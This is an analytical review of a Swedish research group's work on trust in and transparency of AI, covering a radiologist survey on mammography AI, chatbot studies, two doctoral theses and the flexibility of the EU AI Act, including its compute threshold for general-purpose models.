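### What radiologists want to know

*Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening* (Högberg, Larsson and Lång, 2024) reports what people who would have to work with AI said they needed from it. In Sweden, two radiologists examine each screening image, and an AI system can replace or support one of them by giving the image a risk score. In late 2021 the researchers sent an online survey to the 105 members of the Swedish Society of Breast Imaging, and 47 answered. Most respondents were over 50 and had long experience, and 25 had used AI in breast radiology.

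Twenty-five respondents would trust an AI assessment to a high or somewhat high degree, 18 were uncertain and 4 had little trust. The survey then asked which kinds of information would help them judge whether to trust a system:

| Information about | Would help to a high or somewhat high degree |
|---|---|
| How the system keeps learning after its introduction | 83.0% |
| The data used to train it | 76.6% |
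| How experts labelled those data | 74.5% |
| What in the image caused the risk score | 74.5% |
| Which professions took part in its development | 68.1% |
| What would have to differ in the image to change the score | 59.6% |
| The underlying code or algorithms | 36.2% |

The low figure for code supports Larsson's view that opening up the algorithm is not enough, at least for doctors. The high figures are harder to interpret, because it is easy to say yes to more information in a survey. Some respondents thought that radiologists should not need any of it once a system has been certified as a medical device. One pointed out that "few radiologists understand the fundamental physics and algorithms" behind magnetic resonance images either.

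Trust had no statistically significant correlation with respondents' experience of AI or their self-rated knowledge of it. For self-rated knowledge, the correlation was −0.11, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.39 to 0.19. With only 47 respondents, a moderate negative correlation or a weak positive one remains possible, but it is unlikely that the radiologists who rated their knowledge highest were also much more trusting.

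Several respondents wanted proof that a system performs as well as a radiologist, and such evidence has grown since 2021. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the full results of MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, in *The Lancet*. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it. If the survey were repeated today, respondents might well express more trust, even if they knew no more about the code.

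### Chatbots and robots

In the group's chatbot research, too, Haresamudram, van As and Larsson (2025) concluded that completing the task shaped people's views more than anything else. For *Tasks Over Traits*, they ran three experiments with a travel assistant, varying how humanlike its behaviour was, how users interacted with it, and whether it communicated by text or voice. Humanlike behaviour made the assistant seem more likeable and more alive, but had no significant effect on how reliable, intelligent or safe people found it.

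The comparison between text and voice fits this less neatly, because people found text both more trustworthy and more humanlike. Other advantages of text, such as letting the user reread an answer, may explain the difference in trust.

In *Mind and Body*, Haresamudram (2025) examined what kind of mind people attribute to different characters. The study covered 18 mental capacities and 12 characters, including three robots, three chatbots and three voice assistants. A factor analysis, which identifies answers that rise and fall together, reduced the capacities to two groups, one related to carrying out tasks and the other to feeling and reflection.

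The study became part of a wider argument in Haresamudram's thesis, *Interactions with Pseudo-Sapiens* (2025). People seem to think artificial agents have a similar kind of mind regardless of how the agents look, and to see it as different from a human mind. Their trust appears to depend more on how well the agent performs than on how human it seems.

These studies of trust offer little evidence about transparency, because they varied or compared the agents, not what people knew about them. Larsson's work with the Uppsala researchers has a different focus and includes *Young Carers on Social Robots* (2025), written with Tanqueray, Winkle and a fourth author. Lund University lists the paper among the consumer project's publications. It introduces teenagers who informally care for others as a group that robot researchers should consider.

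### Does more information build trust?

The consumer project was based on the hope that better explanations would strengthen trust, but there is little evidence for this. Cookie notices gave people more information, but many stopped reading them. In Kaur's study, explanations encouraged trust in models that did not deserve it. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI Transparency in Practice*, badly designed disclosure can exhaust people, make them cynical or give them a false sense of control.

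The radiologist, chatbot and robot studies did not directly test whether disclosure lowers trust. To test this, researchers would need to give some people more information about a system than others and compare how much they trust it. There are good reasons to expect disclosure to lower trust in some cases. One radiologist in the survey trusted AI on easy images but much less when the breast tissue was hard to assess. If other radiologists learned that a system did badly on such images, they would probably, and rightly, trust it less on them.

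Högberg and colleagues write that blind trust would remove a valuable human check, while general mistrust would make the system pointless, so doctors, patients and developers need to agree on how much trust is appropriate. Larsson and colleagues warn of "transparency washing", in which a company's openness about details distracts from how much power it has.

Trust that matches a system's quality is a better goal than trust regardless of quality. But this goal fits poorly with the project's original description, which treated low trust as a barrier to the use of AI. A company that explained its system honestly might lose customers, but the explanation would still have succeeded in matching trust to quality.

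The argument about accountability has a similar gap. Aula and Erkkilä (2024) observe in *AI and transparency* that people who call for transparency often assume it leads to accountability. Information can lead to accountability only if someone can act on it.

### Two theses on AI transparency

The group's two doctoral theses on the subject, both from June 2025, approach that problem in different ways. In *Making Sense of Medical AI*, Högberg (2025) studied the people who make and use the systems, through interviews with and observations of AI developers, the survey of radiologists, and an analysis of documents from the development of AI transparency standards. Högberg concludes that medical AI is as much a social matter as a technical one, and that what counts as transparent depends on the people involved and their situation.

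Developers train medical AI on "ground truth", the answers they treat as correct, such as an expert's judgement that an image shows cancer. In a separate article, Högberg found that researchers treat these data as something to work around, using expert labels alongside altered or synthetic data. Publishing the training data would therefore not settle whether the system had learned the right thing, because someone would still have to judge whether the labels were correct.

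Söderlund's (2025) thesis, *AI Transparency in Trustworthy AI*, takes a legal approach. Larsson was the main supervisor and Heintz the second. The thesis compares what three EU regulations, on personal data, online platforms and AI, let individuals and oversight bodies find out. It distinguishes four meanings of AI transparency: an objective in its own right, an ideal of good governance, a practical legal tool, and a "floating signifier" (a term that different people use to mean different things).

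Söderlund argues that deliberate secrecy often does more harm than technical complexity. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, for example, involved simple rule-based algorithms that an inspector could have understood. Even a legal right to an explanation can be unclear. During a multi-country study of the right to information about automated decisions, Söderlund noticed that the researchers themselves interpreted the right differently because the language versions of the regulation differ.

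The main conclusion is that individuals' rights to information are useful but cannot make AI trustworthy on their own. Oversight bodies matter more, since EU law now gives them much greater access to the systems. This convincingly answers the problem of the job advertisements, which only someone with access to many users' data could have detected. The question then becomes whether people can trust the authorities, rather than the technology. Söderlund writes that the authorities' effectiveness will depend on their resources, their commitment and their independence from political and industry pressure. Resources were already a concern when Larsson and colleagues wrote about the draft EU AI Act, under which each member state was expected to need between 1 and 25 extra full-time staff for enforcement.

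## The EU AI Act and Larsson's public views on governing AI

The EU had ethics guidelines on AI before it had an AI law. In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 52 experts from universities, companies and civil society, who published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. In *On the Governance of Artificial Intelligence through Ethics Guidelines*, Larsson (2020) asked why the EU had started with ethics and what should come next.

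According to the guidelines, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. The experts left lawfulness aside, although two of their seven requirements, on privacy and on discrimination, overlapped with binding European law. Larsson objected that it was often unclear how guidelines and legislation should fit together. He also found the guidelines much stronger on principles than on procedure, such as how to check whether a company had followed them.

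Some critics saw this weakness as deliberate. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the expert group, called the process "ethics washing" and described how industry representatives and their allies had toned down proposed bans on uses such as autonomous weapons. Thilo Hagendorff, an ethics researcher, argued that companies write ethics codes largely to prevent binding law. Larsson accepted the risk was real, but thought the speed of AI development might matter just as much, because lawmakers needed softer guidance while research caught up. If he was right, binding procedures would follow as a natural second stage, but that stage would "meet considerable resistance" if the guidelines were a way for industry to avoid regulation.

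Later events fit both explanations. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the preamble to the final text refers to the guidelines. But in June 2023 a large group of European companies warned that the Act could stifle innovation, and that autumn France, Germany and Italy reportedly tried to keep general AI models out of it. The explanations are compatible because lawmakers can use guidelines as a first step towards law while companies use them to delay it.

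### A law that changed while lawmakers wrote it

The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than the law governing it. The AI Act is an unusually clear example. The Commission's proposal did not explicitly address generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound). In December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted a version that covered general-purpose AI. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 added duties for "foundation models". By January 2024, a leaked text of the Act used "general-purpose AI model" instead.

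In *Reglering av AI*, Larsson (2023) followed these changes for Tillväxtanalys, a Swedish government agency that evaluates growth policy. In the subtitle, he asks whether the regulation is too little too late or too much too early. He compared the three proposals and interviewed ten experts, including a member of the European Parliament and the official who coordinated Sweden's part in the negotiations. The ten also included his former supervisor Håkan Hydén and his co-author Fredrik Heintz. Larsson used the interviews mainly to check that he had understood the process, so his choice of some close colleagues matters little.

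Larsson concluded that EU lawmakers seemed to want to deal with generative AI and to postpone doing so at the same time. For example, the Council's version left the Commission to specify later how the strictest requirements would apply to general-purpose systems. He thought this made it harder for companies to plan, because parts of the law could change afterwards.

He was also doubtful about regulatory sandboxes, schemes in which companies test new products under an authority's supervision, sometimes with exemptions from the usual rules. He thought it unclear whether anyone besides the participating company learns much from them. A developer that is exempted from documenting its model in a sandbox may also be unable to meet that requirement when it later enters the market. Larsson preferred a milder form, in which supervisory authorities give companies practical legal guidance, and he advised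 Swedish authorities to start planning for it.

The report also contains a good argument against exaggerating the pacing problem. Sweden's Contracts Act dates from 1915 and still works, although people now make contracts in ways that nobody imagined then. Courts can apply a generally worded rule to new situations more easily than they can apply a detailed law about one technology, especially if people disagree about what that technology is.

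### What is fixed, what is flexible, and what each costs

Larsson uses "fixity" for the parts of a law that its text settles, and "flexibility" for the parts that can be adjusted later. In 2024, Larsson, Jockum Hildén and Kasia Söderlund applied the two terms to the leaked text of the Act in *Between Regulatory Fixity and Flexibility in the EU AI Act*. Hildén is a researcher with degrees in law and social science, and Söderlund was then one of Larsson's doctoral students. The finished article appeared in March 2026 as *Implications of regulating a moving target*.

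The fixed parts are those that the Commission, the Council and the Parliament agreed on. The most important is the basic structure, which resembles a product safety law. It sorts AI systems by risk and applies most of its duties to high-risk ones. Companies must evaluate these systems before selling them and throughout their use, and the systems carry the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. Providers must manage risks, control the quality of their data and keep technical documentation, or face fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The rules for systems outside the high-risk category are light or voluntary.

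Fixed rules are predictable, so companies can plan, and an authority can impose a fine without inventing the rule as it goes along. But lawmakers have to commit themselves before they know how the technology will develop. For example, if they define AI too broadly, ordinary software requires a lot of paperwork, and if they define it too narrowly, companies may design their products to fall outside the definition.

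Larsson and colleagues identify four flexible mechanisms. The draft explains how each works and what it may cost:

| Mechanism | What it allows | Who decides | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary codes of conduct | Providers of lower-risk systems can adopt requirements like those for high-risk ones | Providers, encouraged by authorities | Companies can ignore them if that pays better |
| Delegated and implementing acts | The Commission can amend or specify parts of the Act, including the list of high-risk uses | The Commission, with some control by the Parliament or the member states | A system outside the strict rules today may fall under them later |
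| Commission decisions | The Commission can place a particular general-purpose model in the strictest class | The Commission | Classification may become ad hoc |
| Harmonised standards | A provider that follows them can presume that it complies with the Act | European standards bodies | Private, industry-driven organisations shape rules that affect fundamental rights |

The draft raises a constitutional doubt about the second mechanism. Under the EU treaties, the Commission may use delegated acts to change only "non-essential elements" of a law, but the list of high-risk uses seems essential to a law built around risk. The EU's Court of Justice could in principle annul the delegation, though Larsson and colleagues think this unlikely.

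Their practical objection is more persuasive. Even if the Commission gives companies two years to comply after adding a use to the list, a developer that kept poor records when it collected and labelled its training data may never be able to reconstruct them. Larsson and colleagues compare unpredictable classification to retroactive law, which attaches new consequences to things people have already done.

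In the 2026 article, Larsson and colleagues also worry about democracy, and call the shift of power to the Commission and the standards bodies "problematic". Standards are formally voluntary, but most companies will follow them because that is the safest way to show compliance. Consumer groups, trade unions and small firms have little insight into the organisations that write the standards.

The draft assumed that the standards would be in place when the Act began to apply. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and was to apply in stages over the next three years, with most high-risk duties due in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those duties, to December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as recruitment, partly because the standards were late. The dates belong to the fixed part of the Act, so a company that had prepared for 2026 had reason to doubt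 that part too. Since lawmakers can always amend the fixed part, it differs from the flexible part in degree, and the draft itself describes a continuum between the two.

Its evidence, legislative texts and legal theory, is enough to show who can change which rules. The claim that unpredictability damages trust in the law needs other evidence, such as interviews with companies about whether unpredictability has led them to delay or move a product.

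### The line at 10²⁵ operations

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can do many different tasks and be built into many products. Every provider of such a model has duties, mostly to document it. Stricter duties apply if the model poses "systemic risk", meaning it could harm health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the harm could spread through the products built on it. The Act presumes this risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

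In *Flip or Flop?*, Larsson and Hildén (2025) question whether the amount of computation used to train a model shows its risk to society. Their abstract mistakenly describes the measure as operations "per second", which is a computer's speed, while the Act counts the total number of operations over the whole training.

A common estimate of that total is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training process works out how to correct it. Two imaginary models show what the line does:

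- With 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, training takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations. This is below the line.
- With 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, it takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. This is above it.

The second model took four times as much computation to train, but the calculation doesn't show how many people use either model, what they use it for, or whether anyone has tested it for dangerous abilities. Larsson and Hildén call the whole design "seemingly flexible, unpredictable, partly voluntary and somewhat random".

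"Random" seems too strong. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and a company can estimate the computation before training starts, when nobody can yet test the result. Exceeding the threshold also creates only a presumption, which a provider can contest by arguing that its model's capabilities do not justify the label. The threshold is defensible as a first filter, though it is a poor measure of danger.

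Such a threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve, because a given ability then takes less computation. If better methods cut the computation needed for the larger model to a quarter, a company could build an equally capable model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations and stay below the threshold. Interest in this problem grew in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek presented a strong model despite limited access to advanced hardware. The legal news service Out-Law reported afterwards that EU policymakers were considering changing the threshold.

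As hardware gets cheaper and more efficient, more companies can afford to exceed the regulatory threshold, even with models that are no longer among the most capable. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

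According to the Act's preamble, the threshold should be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve, and supplemented with benchmarks. The Commission can make these changes through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects in time. The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its size, number of users and capabilities.

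If cheap computation pushes ordinary models over the threshold, the natural response is to raise it, which would free their providers from duties. Designation, by contrast, adds duties, and a provider whose model is below the threshold cannot rule it out by calculating how much computation was used. Larsson's concern about predictability therefore applies more to designation than to the threshold.

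### Hiring, definitions and AI agents

The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use of AI, and Larsson has studied how employers use it. In *The Artificial Recruiter* (2024), he, Jim White and Claire Ingram Bogusz analysed questionnaires from 10 of Sweden's 50 largest recruitment agencies and from 100 companies with more than 100 employees. All of them recruited through large platforms such as Facebook and LinkedIn, but most did not think of this as using AI, even though the platforms' algorithms help decide who sees a job advertisement. Employers who do not know they are using AI can hardly check it for discrimination. The questionnaires measured awareness and reported use, not how often discrimination occurred.

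In the 2020 article, Larsson called the definition of AI "a form of conceptual control" because it influences which systems people think of regulating. He had similarly argued that the word "copy" kept copyright law tied to an old approach. He returned to the subject of metaphor in a 2026 paper on imagination and AI regulation, written with the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo, among others.

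Agentic AI, meaning systems that act with little oversight, gained attention after lawmakers had finished the Act, and people still debate whether the Act covers it adequately. Larsson co-wrote an ACM text on the Act in 2024 and the ACM brief on agentic AI in 2025.

### Larsson's position and its critics

Larsson has also presented his views to readers outside his field. He wrote about fixity and flexibility in the EU AI Act for Swedish lawyers in *Mellan juridisk fixering och flexibilitet i den europeiska AI-förordningen* (2024), published in the bar association's journal. His fullest statement for a general audience is *Flexibly unpredictable?*, a chapter in *Algorithmic Rule* (2025), an anthology from the Foundation for European Progressive Studies.

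In the chapter, he calls the choice between fast technology and slow law "a false dichotomy". Even a fast-moving field needs rules about risks that matter to society, and good rules can help a technology spread, as safety standards did for aeroplanes. But he does not think faster legislation would solve the problem, because too much change is expensive and confusing, and people need time to get used to a new norm. He puts more hope in supervisory authorities, which he thinks need to learn more about AI, explain how the law applies and work together, since no single authority can master discrimination, medical devices, financial markets and cybersecurity.

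Larsson describes the March 2023 open letter in which more than 31,000 people urged developers to stop training their most advanced AI models for at least six months and warned that humans might lose control of AI. He presents it alongside concerns that AI discriminates while companies avoid responsibility, and that the Act will stifle innovation. He neither endorses nor dismisses the letter, but he observes that EU lawmakers responded mainly to the other two concerns. The risks he discusses himself are mostly nearer-term ones, such as disinformation, bias and the use of copyrighted training data.

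Many critics of the Act think it is too rigid. The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union’s AI Act* (2025) warns that a definition that looks broad in 2025 may be irrelevant by 2027, and that the Commission has too little power to fix the Act's weaknesses. Defossez and Napier's *Is the EU AI Act future proof?* (2026) also blames the Act's static classification of risk. Claudio Radaelli says the EU chose a design with "limited room for adaptive regulation" (quoted in the University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns*).

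Others stress the Act's uncertainty. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act turns systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category. Cabral concludes in *Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems Under the AI Act* that the fast procedure for amending the high-risk list protects neither people's fundamental rights nor legal certainty for businesses. He would have preferred a general test for high risk. Such a test would stay current longer than a list, but companies would have to judge for themselves whether their products met it.

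Larsson's work helps explain how both groups can be right. A power to change a rule keeps it up to date only if someone uses that power, but companies have to plan for possible changes either way. In April 2026 the compute threshold was old, and nobody knew whether or when the Commission would change it. A published schedule for reviewing the threshold, with the criteria stated in advance, would reduce both problems.

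Larsson's own answer is that public authorities should interpret the law better. This is sensible for high-risk systems, where national authorities do most of the supervising and can tell a company early how they read the law. It is less reassuring for general-purpose models, because the AI Office, which supervises them, is part of the Commission. Relying on the office's guidance would give more influence to the institution whose growing power Larsson finds problematic.
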